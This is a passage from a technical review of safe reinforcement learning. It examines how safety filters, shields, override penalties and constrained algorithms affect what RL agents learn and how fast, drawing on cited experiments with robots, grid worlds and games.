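An override penalty that grows with the size of the correction again gives the agent a slope to follow. If the penalty is 0.5 times the squared correction, choosing 1.6 incurs a penalty of 0.18, and the slope there becomes −0.6. This works when the filter is part of the environment, because the critic then learns the penalty together with the reward.

When the filter is part of the policy, the zero in the chain rule cancels the slope of the penalty too, so the penalty can only work if it reaches the actor by a route that bypasses the filter. Earlier work added the squared correction directly to the actor's training objective. This term considers only the current step, and its gradient shrinks to zero at the limit, so it can bring the cart's chosen velocity down to 1 but no further. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a second critic that uses the chosen action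 to predict all future corrections. In their illustration, this moved the policy past the limit and into the safe set.

Both remedies improved TD3 with the filter inside the policy on all four tasks. The second critic did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and heating tasks, and the simpler term did better on the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles and the best safe actions are usually at the limit anyway. On each task, at least one of the two remedied versions matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, but both took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method and don't count the work of finding that weight.

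In principle, an override penalty doesn't lower the best reward an agent can earn while the filter is running, because the agent can choose the safe action the filter would have executed, get the same result and avoid the penalty. This is an advantage over penalizing unsafe behavior directly, where the size of the penalty has to be set correctly to produce the right policy.

In practice the penalty weight still matters, because an agent that explores at random near a limit will sometimes cross it and be penalized, which gives it an incentive to stay farther away. Markgraf and colleagues found that larger weights could make performance on the pendulum much worse, and that a penalty slightly lowered A2C's return on the navigation task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that larger penalties made a simulated running robot's final policy safer but reduced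 its return.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared size of the correction. Unlike a constant penalty, this penalises a reckless choice more than a near miss. They tested their methods in simulation and on a small real drone. A controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, because the two kept counteracting each other. One trained with the filter and a penalty flew more smoothly and tracked the path better.

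### Algorithms that no longer agree

Overrides also lead algorithms that would otherwise learn the same policy to learn different ones. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model overrides with a modified-action Markov decision process. This is an ordinary MDP with an extra rule, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this probability is π(a | s).

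Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road or a side road. The side road earns a reward of 3. On the main road, the robot earns 10 for going fast, 4 for going slowly and 0 for stopping. A supervisor replaces "fast" with "stop" four times out of five, so trying to go fast earns 2 on average. The learner stores executed actions, and we ignore discounting.

The most direct learning target is total reward. An evolution strategy, for instance, tries whole policies and keeps those that score well. It would find that the robot should take the main road and go slowly, which earns a reward of 4.

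Q-learning instead targets Bellman optimality, meaning that its estimates must satisfy the Bellman equation, which uses the highest action value at the next state. The learner credits a result to "fast" only when the robot actually goes fast, so its estimate for that action is 10. The robot therefore takes the main road and keeps trying to go fast, but earns 2. Langlois and Everitt prove that, in general, a policy that satisfies the equation is optimal for an environment without overrides.

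A third target, used by the Sarsa algorithm, replaces the highest value at the next state with the value of the next action. With overrides, "the next action" can mean the one the agent's policy picks (Langlois and Everitt's "virtual" version) or the one that is executed (their "empirical" version).

| Learning target | Choice of road | Choice on the main road | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
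| Total reward | main | slow | 4 |
| Bellman optimality (Q-learning) | main | fast | 2 |
| Policy value, virtual Sarsa | main | fast | 2 |
| Policy value, empirical Sarsa | side | fast | 3 |

Empirical Sarsa gives the main road a value of 2 because the robot usually stops there, so the robot takes the side road. On the main road, though, it would still try to go fast, because Empirical Sarsa allows for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. In some problems, this target has no solution.

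Without the supervisor, all four would take the main road and go fast, for a reward of 10. Whether an algorithm is on-policy does not explain the difference, although earlier researchers had suggested it did. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but the virtual one learns the same policy as Q-learning.

Storing the action the learner chose can remove the disagreement, because the supervisor then becomes part of the environment and "fast" gets its true average of 2. Q-learning then chooses to go slowly and earns 4. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the override depends only on the state and what the policy does there, and not on how the policy behaves in other states.

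Their convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa require the robot to execute every action in every state infinitely often. The robot can meet this condition in the example because the supervisor lets through one fast attempt in five. If a filter always blocks an action, the robot cannot meet the condition, and its estimate for that action may stay at its initial value, as on the grid.

### Taking the filter away

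An agent can do well with a filter without learning what the filter is for. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play two-player Snake, where a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other. The filter looked a limited number of moves ahead and blocked any move with too high a risk of collision.

An agent with this filter doesn't crash during training, so it never receives the penalty for crashing, and a blocked move can look as good as any other. To correct this, Könighofer and colleagues also trained agents that lost 100 points for every blocked move. They then tested each policy over 1,000 games with the filter and 1,000 without it. These are the results for an agent with incentives to play aggressively:

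| Training | Wins without the filter | Wins with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 |
| Filter that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same filter with a penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Filter that blocks risks above 50%, with a penalty | 741 | 925 |

The training method made little difference with the filter on. Without it, the agent that had learned from its own crashes won most often, and penalties for blocked moves closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties may come too early, because they fall on moves that could lead to a crash several steps later. This makes it harder for the agent to learn which moves actually cause crashes.

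Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, had much more success with penalties. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They used a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from danger. The filter limits the speed at which the robot may approach an obstacle to a fixed multiple of its distance from it, and projects any faster choice onto that limit. The penalty depends on how far the choice broke this rule and how much the filter had to change it. They tested the policies in 1,000 random environments:

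| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with only the filter did worse than an agent that had never had one. Almost all of the improvement in unfiltered behaviour came from the penalty, since adding the filter to the penalty raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%. The filter helped more when the robot's movements were noisy, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%. It also prevented violations during training, which a penalty alone cannot do.

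One possible reason the result was better than in Snake is that the robot's penalty is immediate and depends on how far its choice was from a safe one. In Snake, every blocked move carried the same 100-point penalty.

Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because a humanoid robot has little spare computing time and its sensors are noisy. A robot trained with both the filter and the penalty then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. But a success rate of 92.7% still means 73 failures in 1,000 attempts, so the penalty cannot replace a safety guarantee.

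Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that dependence on the filter is much less of a problem if the filter stays on after training. Oh and colleagues proved that a sufficiently permissive filter need not prevent the agent from reaching the best safe policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment for this reason. Its robots experience the consequences of each override as they learn, and adopt strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

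## Experiments in which constraints slowed learning

A safety filter can slow learning even if it never overrides the agent. With masking, the agent chooses only among safe actions and its choice is always carried out, so it cannot credit a result to the wrong action. Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021), in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds*, used masking on a very small problem, and the agent still learned worse than it did without masking.

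### One forbidden square

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| start | clear | exit |
| forbidden | clear | clear |
| goal | clear | clear |

The agent earns 50 points for visiting the goal and loses 1 point per step. An episode (one attempt) ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 50 steps, so the agent must visit the goal before crossing the grid. Every move succeeds.

Lenaers and van Otterlo repeated the training 50 times, for 1,000 episodes each time. The agent learned by the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an action's value from the total reward collected by the end of the episode. It made one move in ten at random. The agent performed worse when one square was forbidden, although it then had fewer states to explore.

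They conjecture that learning suffers when fewer paths lead to the states an agent needs to reach, and that the number of paths matters more than the number of states. In the open grid, the agent can enter the goal from above or from the right, but the forbidden square leaves only the entrance from the right. They did not test this conjecture, and the forbidden square also changes several other things.

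One of these is the best attainable return. In the open grid, the shortest route takes two steps to the goal and four to the exit, for a return of 50 − 6 = 44. The forbidden square lengthens the trip to the goal to four steps, which lowers the best return to 42. Even an agent that learned perfectly would therefore score two points lower with the constraint.

The exit also lowers the average return by about 1.5 points, because the only safe first move leads to the top middle square, which is next to the exit. Even an agent that knows the best route will sometimes make a random move there and end the episode with −2 points. With three directions to choose from, this happens in roughly one episode in 30. In the open grid, the best route to the goal never passes next to the exit.

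The exit does more harm at the start of training, when the agent knows nothing. If the agent chose evenly among the available directions and had no 50-step limit, it would reach the goal before the exit in half of its episodes in the open grid, where both are equally far from the start. With the forbidden square, it would do so in only one episode in six. In the other five, it would learn that each step lowers its score, which makes leaving at once look like the best plan.

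A different forbidden square would help to separate these explanations:

| Forbidden square | Ways into the goal | Best return | Chance that a random agent reaches the goal before the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 44 | 50% |
| centre left (tested) | 1 | 42 | 17% |
| bottom middle (not tested) | 1 | 44 | 42% |

Forbidding the bottom middle square should slow learning about as much as forbidding the centre left one if the number of entrances is the main cause, but much less if the main causes are the longer route and the nearby exit.

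### Crossing the lava

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained one agent with their shield and one without, both using PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and compared the learning curves. The shield pairs each state with the probability of failure still allowed from that state.

| Task | States | Limit on the probability of failure | Training steps | Speed with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
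| Keeping a media buffer filled | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 | slightly slower |
| Avoiding bombs, 9×9 grid | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 | slightly slower |
| Avoiding bombs, 15×15 grid | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 | slightly slower |
| Crossing lava, two 20×20 grids | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 | much slower |
| Pacman with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 | slightly slower |

On the lava grids, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far side. Without a safety limit, the best route is straight up, and PPO learned it almost immediately. But 4% of moves go in a wrong direction, split evenly among the other three. A single move with lava on one side therefore has a 1.3% chance of ending in the lava, more than the 1% allowed for the whole episode. The shielded agent had to find a bridge on one grid and a way around the lava on the other.

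These results are easier to interpret than those from the 3×3 grid because the shielded agent eventually earned a reward of 1, or almost 1, on all the lava and bomb grids. The safe route was longer but earned about the same reward, so the learning curves differ only by a delay. The shielded agent needed at most 100,000 steps on any task, so the delay was limited.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that the restrictiveness of the safety requirement "may explain" the slow learning on the lava grids. The shield also enlarges the state and action spaces, which could slow learning, but it does so on every task, and only the lava grids were much slower. A strict limit alone doesn't explain the delay either, because the media buffer had a limit ten times stricter and only a slight delay. They report only for the lava grids that the limit ruled out the route an unshielded agent would take. This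 supports their explanation, but the tasks differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested strictness more directly with two other algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Both seemed to learn the limits but failed to earn the available reward on some tasks, so the researchers raised the limit 50-fold, to 0.5, and trained them for longer. CPO then learned roughly the best policy for the media buffer and the small bomb grid, though much more slowly than PPO with the shield, while PPO-Lagrangian did not do so for either task. On both lava grids, neither algorithm converged within a million steps, even with the looser limit.

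The strictness of the limit is therefore at most part of the reason these two algorithms failed. The test also changed several training settings, including the number of steps collected before each update, so CPO's improvement may have more than one cause. For PPO-Lagrangian, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspect that the multiplier adjusted too slowly. It started at 10, and at that value the expected penalty for a route with a one in ten chance of failure cancels a reward of 1.

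### A robot that did not learn to walk safely

Larger experiments with simulated robots are harder to interpret because their main figures combine the effects of slow learning and lost value. Ray and colleagues' average score of 0.24 for PPO-Lagrangian, mentioned in the opening section, comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The cause of that score is clearer from their results for each robot than from the average.

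Ray and colleagues used three robots: Point, which slides and turns on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. They trained agents for 10 million steps with Point and Car and for 100 million with Doggo. The cost limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. In the table, TRPO is the unconstrained algorithm on which CPO is based. The table divides each agent's return, and the amount by which it exceeded the limit, by the corresponding values for unconstrained PPO.

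| Algorithm | Return with Point | Return with Car | Return with Doggo | Excess cost, all robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.44 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The clearest case of a constraint interfering with learning involves Doggo, a legged robot. Unconstrained agents learned to make it walk and earned high returns, but the two Lagrangian agents, which came close to meeting the limit, earned almost nothing after 100 million steps. Safe routes to the goals evidently existed, because Point and Car agents faced the same kinds of layout and earned at least a third of the unconstrained return while roughly keeping to the limit. Doggo may need more room to turn, but that seems unlikely to account for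 a loss of 95% or more.

A likely explanation is that a robot learning to walk stumbles into hazards before its walking earns much reward, while standing still violates no constraint. Ray and colleagues conclude only that existing algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. They did not test why, which they could have done by, for example, first teaching the robot to walk in an empty arena.

TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.51 in layouts with some hazards and 0.15 in layouts with many. PPO-Lagrangian's score fell from 0.35 to 0.13. More hazards block more routes, but they probably also lower the value of the best safe policy, so these figures can't show how much of the drop came from worse learning.

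### Telling slow learning from a lower optimum

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight constrained algorithms on an updated version of the benchmark. On six tasks that reward a robot for running fast, PPO-Lagrangian lowered cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. The speed limit in these tasks explains most of the lost reward. According to *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), the robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds half of its maximum speed in training, and its reward is proportional to its forward progress. Even an agent that learned perfectly would therefore lose about half of its reward by obeying the limit.

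The results on the button tasks are more ambiguous. The robot must press the right button while avoiding wrong buttons, hazards and moving obstacles. PPO, which doesn't take the safety constraints into account, incurred between 4 and 16 times the permitted cost. Among the constrained agents that stayed within the cost limit, the best earned about a fifth of PPO's reward, and most earned less than a tenth. That could mean that safe agents can earn very little on these tasks or that the algorithms learned badly.

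In some cases, a comparison between agents can settle the matter. If any agent earns a certain reward within the limit, the best safe policy must be worth at least that much, so an agent that earns less has lost the difference through poor learning. Ji and colleagues compared different implementations of the same algorithms:

| Task and algorithm | Reward relative to PPO | Cost relative to the limit |
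|---|---|---|
| Point robot to goals, TRPO-Lagrangian, their own code | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| The same, Ray and colleagues' code | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| The same, a third implementation | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid running, PPO-Lagrangian, their own code | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| The same, Ray and colleagues' code | 0.07 | 0.09 |

All five agents kept to the limit. The humanoid agent that scored 0.07 therefore missed at least nine tenths of the reward available to a safe agent, and the constraint itself does not explain that loss. Unconstrained PPO can also fall short of its optimum. On a few tasks, mostly circling and pushing, some constrained agents earned more than it did.

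These scores measure the policy at the end of training. *Safety-Gymnasium* is typical in this respect. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare the return and cost of the final policy. A low final score could come from an agent that was still improving when training stopped or from one that had been stuck since the beginning.

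### The same tasks in 2025

*PROSH* reports training curves for newer algorithms on six of these tasks, with stricter limits of 5 or 10 unsafe steps per episode. Its method, ProSh, learns from experience how many unsafe steps each action leads to. When the agent's chosen action would exceed the remaining budget of unsafe steps, ProSh mixes it with the action it estimates to be safest.

On two running tasks and two circling tasks, ProSh earned about as much as CPO or more, and it stayed within the limit except during the first few steps of the circling tasks. On the two tasks with goals and hazards, ProSh earned less than CPO, but CPO broke the limit. Only PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining budget to the state, was always safe on these two tasks, and it earned only a tiny reward.

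PPO-Saute did well on the hopping task, where it was safe and earned the highest reward of all the algorithms. A hopping robot can obey a speed limit by doing the same thing more slowly, but a robot surrounded by hazards has to find a different route, and the layout changes with every episode. PPO-Saute also aims to keep every episode within the budget, not just the average. A typical run lasted a million steps, a tenth as long as Ray and colleagues' runs with the same two robots, so PPO-Saute might have earned more with further training. The study included no unconstrained agent, so it does not measure how much the constraints slowed learning overall.

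### Longer plans and rarer rewards

On the 3×3 grid, the lava grids and the tasks with goals and hazards, the constraint blocked the easiest route, so the agent needed a longer plan. On the two kinds of grid, the agent was also less likely to find the reward by chance. No experiment with a safety constraint varied one of these two factors while holding the other fixed. Lenaers and van Otterlo varied them in experiments without a safety constraint.

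In the first, the agent had to visit certain squares in order. The shortest and easiest sequence consisted of two neighbouring squares, and the longest required the agent to go to the far corner and back. Lenaers and van Otterlo counted how often the agent came within 10% of the best return after 1,000 episodes. For the two longer sequences, this share dropped steeply when the grid grew from 3×3 to 4×4, and on a 7×7 grid the agent had practically no chance of success. The shortest sequence was easier on grids of the same size, so grid size alone doesn't explain the difference.

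The second experiment kept the plan the same and changed how often the agent received a reward. On a 5×5 grid, the agent had to visit three squares in order and then leave, which takes at least 16 steps. When the only reward came at the end, the agent rarely earned it, and its average return stayed just below zero. Lenaers and van Otterlo then added small rewards for progress through the sequence, chosen so that the best policy stayed the same. The average return rose substantially. Long plans are therefore hard to learn at least partly because the agent rarely receives the reward. Adding the same small rewards on the 3×3 grid would show whether the forbidden square slowed learning for this reason, but Lenaers and van Otterlo did not try this.

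The standard Safety Gym tasks already give the robot a bonus for every bit of progress towards its goal, so rare rewards can't explain Doggo's failure. The bonus may even make detours harder to learn. When a hazard lies in the way, the robot earns less for going around it than for walking straight through, and only the penalty on cost pushes it to take the longer route.

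## When constraints cost nothing or speed learning up

The Doggo agents had to learn to walk and to avoid hazards at the same time, from a reward that included a penalty. With a safety filter, the agent only has to learn the task. Oh and colleagues prove that if the filter forbids only what it must, the agent can still reach the best safe policy. In some experiments it also reaches that policy sooner.

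### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, in each of its states, the agent has at least one action guaranteed to keep it in the set. If the set also contains no failure states, an agent inside it can stay safe forever. Combining two of these failure-free sets gives another, so there is a largest one. From any state outside the largest set, every policy has some chance of eventually failing. If a policy had no chance of failing, the states it could visit would form another failure-free controlled-invariant set, and adding them would enlarge the largest set, which is impossible.

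Inside this set, the perfect filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces unsafe ones. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter executes when the agent chooses a in state s, the agent faces a filtered problem with these transition probabilities and rewards:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

Oh and colleagues assume that every run starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. They then prove three things:

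- The agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
- Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem.
- A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered problem, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

The filter ensures safety by definition. A fixed filter and a fixed environment together form an MDP, so the algorithm converges if its own requirements, such as trying every action often enough, hold in that MDP.

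To prove optimality, they compare two Bellman equations. The best safe policy takes a maximum over the safe actions in each state, while the best policy in the filtered problem takes a maximum over all actions after each has passed through φ. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones, so both maxima are over the same values. On the square beside the ice, for example, the filter turns "right" into "up", so 6.56 appears twice among that square's values, which doesn't change the maximum. Since each Bellman equation has only one solution, the optimal values agree in every state. A policy's value in the filtered problem is the value of the actions the filter executes, so if the policy is within ε of optimal there, those actions are within ε of the best safe policy's value.

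The benchmark is the best safe policy, so on the grid the robot still loses 0.66 compared with the unconstrained optimum. The theorem also puts no limit on how long learning takes. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work.

Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that convergence guarantees still hold with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP. But their shield may forbid some safe actions, so the best policy it permits may be worse than the best safe one. They add that if the shield picks a replacement action at random, the probabilities must stay constant during training, because otherwise the environment changes while the agent is learning about it.

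### When the best policy is already safe

A constraint does not lower the best achievable value if some optimal policy for the unconstrained problem already satisfies it. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, try to guarantee this through the reward. They assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, and conclude that no unsafe action can be optimal. A filter could then remove all unsafe actions without lowering the optimal value.

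The conclusion holds if rewards are never negative, but it can fail if each step carries a penalty. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and carries no bonus, the penalty is 1 point for each step, and the penalty for a crash is 2. Without discounting, an agent that crashes at once loses 2 points and an agent that finishes the task loses 10, so the best unconstrained policy is to crash. For the constraint not to lower the best possible return, the penalty for a crash would have to be larger than the total penalty for the rest of the task.

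### A simulated car on two tasks

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on the two Safety Gymnasium tasks from the opening section. In Goal, a car has to reach a fixed point without touching pillars or walls. In Circle, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

They built two filters that both use a fallback policy trained to avoid failure. The rollout filter simulates the agent's proposed action followed by the fallback policy, for up to 100 steps, and allows the action if the car can safely come to a stop. The value filter relies on a neural network's estimate of safety, which can be wrong. The agents with filters learned with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The comparison agents used either SAC without a filter or CPO. Each method had five training runs of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

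| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout filter | none | none | same as SAC | highest |
| SAC, value filter | few | few | same as SAC | about the same as SAC |
| SAC, no filter | second most | most | – | – |
| CPO | most | second most | much lower | close to nothing |

With longer training, CPO caught up with unfiltered SAC on both Goal and Circle, but on Circle it never reached the return of the agent with the rollout filter.

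All three SAC agents converged within the budget. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter converged much faster than the others, while on Goal the filters made little difference to convergence speed. Oh and colleagues suggest that the layouts explain this difference. On Circle, an agent that tries to go faster is more likely to hit the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted attempts. On Goal, the car often starts with a clear path, so there is less to prevent. Counting how often the filter intervened on each task could test this explanation.

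The unfiltered SAC agent still had a safety signal, because a violation ended its episode and it lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. The experiment therefore compares a filter with a crude penalty. An agent that could drive through pillars and continue might have earned more than any agent in the experiment.

The experiment also doesn't show that the filtered agents found the best safe policy, because nobody calculated that policy's value. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter earned more than the agent with the value filter and had no violations, so the agent with the value filter had not found the best safe policy.

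### What the agent no longer has to learn

A filter can save a lot of time when many steps have a fatal action. Suppose an agent has to take 20 steps in a row, and at each step one of its four actions leads off a cliff. An agent that chooses at random reaches the reward at the end about once in 315 runs (0.3%). If a filter masks the fatal actions, the same agent finishes every run. Without the filter, an agent that stores its estimates in a table would also have to fall at least once from each of the 20 places to learn that all of them are dangerous. But if only one of the 20 steps has a fatal action, the random agent already finishes 75% of its runs, and the filter saves much less time.

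The benefit depends on what the filter removes, which here is only dead ends. In Lenaers and van Otterlo's experiment, the forbidden square blocked a short route to the reward, and the agent learned worse.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, measured this effect in six small worlds where the agent sees only part of the state and reward is rare. In one of them, a maze with hidden traps, an agent acting at random hit a trap after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it couldn't hit a trap and reached the exit after about 47 steps. Averaged over the six worlds, an unshielded learner broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and a shielded one in none. The shielded agents also usually learned faster.

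The exception was Evade, a world where the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The shield raised a random agent's chance of success from about 1% to 8%, but learning barely improved. The shield rarely restricted the agent, and the collisions it prevented were unlikely anyway.

Some of the speed-up in these worlds comes from knowledge that isn't strictly about safety. The shield also kept the agent out of places from which it could no longer reach its goal, even if those places were safe. To do this, it had to track which states the agent might be in. Carr and colleagues gave some agents this tracking information without the shield, which helped them, but less than the shield did. The shield mattered most where the task was otherwise hard to learn, since an agent that could see the whole state quickly learned the best policy in all six worlds without a shield.

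A shield can contain very specific knowledge. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres and fills at up to 2 litres per second while its valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it above 93 litres. An agent without the shield has to learn this by breaking one of the rules. Q-learning and Sarsa both found the best policy with and without the shield, but significantly sooner with it.

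In their simulated driving task, the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield that controlled when a submarine could surface made no difference to performance. In two grid worlds, the shielded agents tended to learn faster, but they also made extra updates. Whenever the shield rejected an action, the agent updated its estimates for both the rejected action and the executed one, and in some versions it made up to four updates from a single step. Giving the unshielded agent the same number of updates would show how much of the gain came from the shield.

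More recent experiments also suggest that constraints can speed up learning. Oh and colleagues cite Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' work on filtering during training as evidence that filters speed up convergence. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with and without a shield in two grid worlds, with five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Agents shielded with a risk limit of either 1% or 0.1% earned high reward early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In the second, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid being caught.

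In both worlds, the agent gained a point for succeeding and lost a point for failing, so the shield and the reward favoured much the same behaviour. But on the lava grids of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shield blocked the route that the unshielded agent preferred, and it slowed PPO considerably.

### Higher scores without faster learning

An agent can earn more reward during training without learning faster, because the filter raises the score whenever it prevents a penalized failure. This matters for interpreting the Pac-Man experiment in Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), where the agent loses 500 points if a ghost catches it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* tests a shield over 300 training episodes of the game. The shield blocks an action if its risk is too high compared with the safest action available.

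| Maze and number of ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, two | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10, three | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, four | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score by 469 points because it delayed Pac-Man's capture, which let him collect more dots. The agent still never won, since the shield looked only ten steps ahead, which wasn't enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding him.

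Jansen and colleagues also varied how much of a simulated warehouse the shield covered. The agent drove a forklift among other forklifts, and most of the danger was near the exit. The agent completed 16% of its episodes successfully with no shield, 31% with a shield covering the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield covering eight. Covering more crossings made little further difference. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from the few places where a mistake is likely, though these scores too combine the effect of the agent's learning with that of the shield preventing mistakes directly.

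### When the filter is too cautious

A filter that forbids safe actions can keep the agent from learning that they are safe. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The designer gives their shield only a list of possible transitions, and the shield estimates the probabilities while the agent trains.

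Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A pessimistic shield blocks the action. The agent then collects no more data on it, so the estimate never improves and the action stays blocked, even if its true risk is 10%. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues make 5% of steps random and exempt them from the shield, which gives up some safety to gain information. Without this exemption, the agent missed better routes in two of their five environments.

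Pessimism didn't always make the agent safer. In an environment where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found a mediocre route early and gathered a lot of data on it. Other routes then looked riskier only because the agent had tried them less, so the shield kept it on the familiar route, even though a safer one may have existed.

They also varied how many steps ahead the shield looks. One environment rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous. The averages over 100 repetitions were:

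| Steps the shield looks ahead | Reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Extending the shield's lookahead from 6 steps to 50 reduced reward by about 0.15 for each percentage point of risk removed. Extending it from 100 to 200 reduced reward by about 2.8 per point, some eighteen times as much. Part of this loss comes from safety itself, because the agent has to skip the dangerous checkpoints. But the shield also uses the worst plausible probability at every step, so its risk estimates become more pessimistic as the lookahead gets longer.

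The effect of looking further ahead varied by environment. In an environment full of sinkholes, looking 50 steps ahead instead of 6 raised the reward from 48.5 to 57.1 with almost no change in risk. In another, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

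A shield that changes during training also violates the theorem's assumption that the filter is fixed. In three of the five environments, the agent's reward dropped when the shield first updated, after 1,000 episodes, and the agent then had to adapt to the new shield.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) also learn a model during training. Their shield allows the agent's action only if the model predicts that a simple backup controller could still return the system to a region known to be safe. When balancing a pole on a cart, the agent reached its best performance more than ten times sooner than agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. But it also practised inside the learned model, unlike the other two, so the shield may not have caused the speed-up. The agent also violated the safety constraints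 some of the time early in training, before the model was accurate.

On a version of the task that rewards moving the cart at a set speed, the shielded agent earned only 30.7, compared with 152.0 for CPO. CPO stayed safe with probability 0.98, the same level that Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem guarantees for the shield, so that level of safety didn't require giving up four fifths of the return. Two other filtering methods, which used the exact dynamics, earned only 43.2 and 65.1, so errors in the learned model probably weren't the main cause of the shield's low return.

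The most extreme case was a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward. It never fell and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the shield overrode the agent at every step, so every action came from the backup controller. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends heavily on how good the backup controller is and how large a region it can keep safe.

Designers can also loosen a shield over time. Jansen and colleagues relax theirs when the agent stops making progress and tighten it again when progress resumes. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then removed it. When they switched it off suddenly, the agents broke the safety rule 1,867 times during training, averaged over the six worlds. When they instead applied it with a gradually falling probability, there were 27 violations, and reward stayed close to the shielded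 level. Loosening suits a shield that is stricter than necessary, as long as occasional violations are acceptable.

### The cost of building the filter

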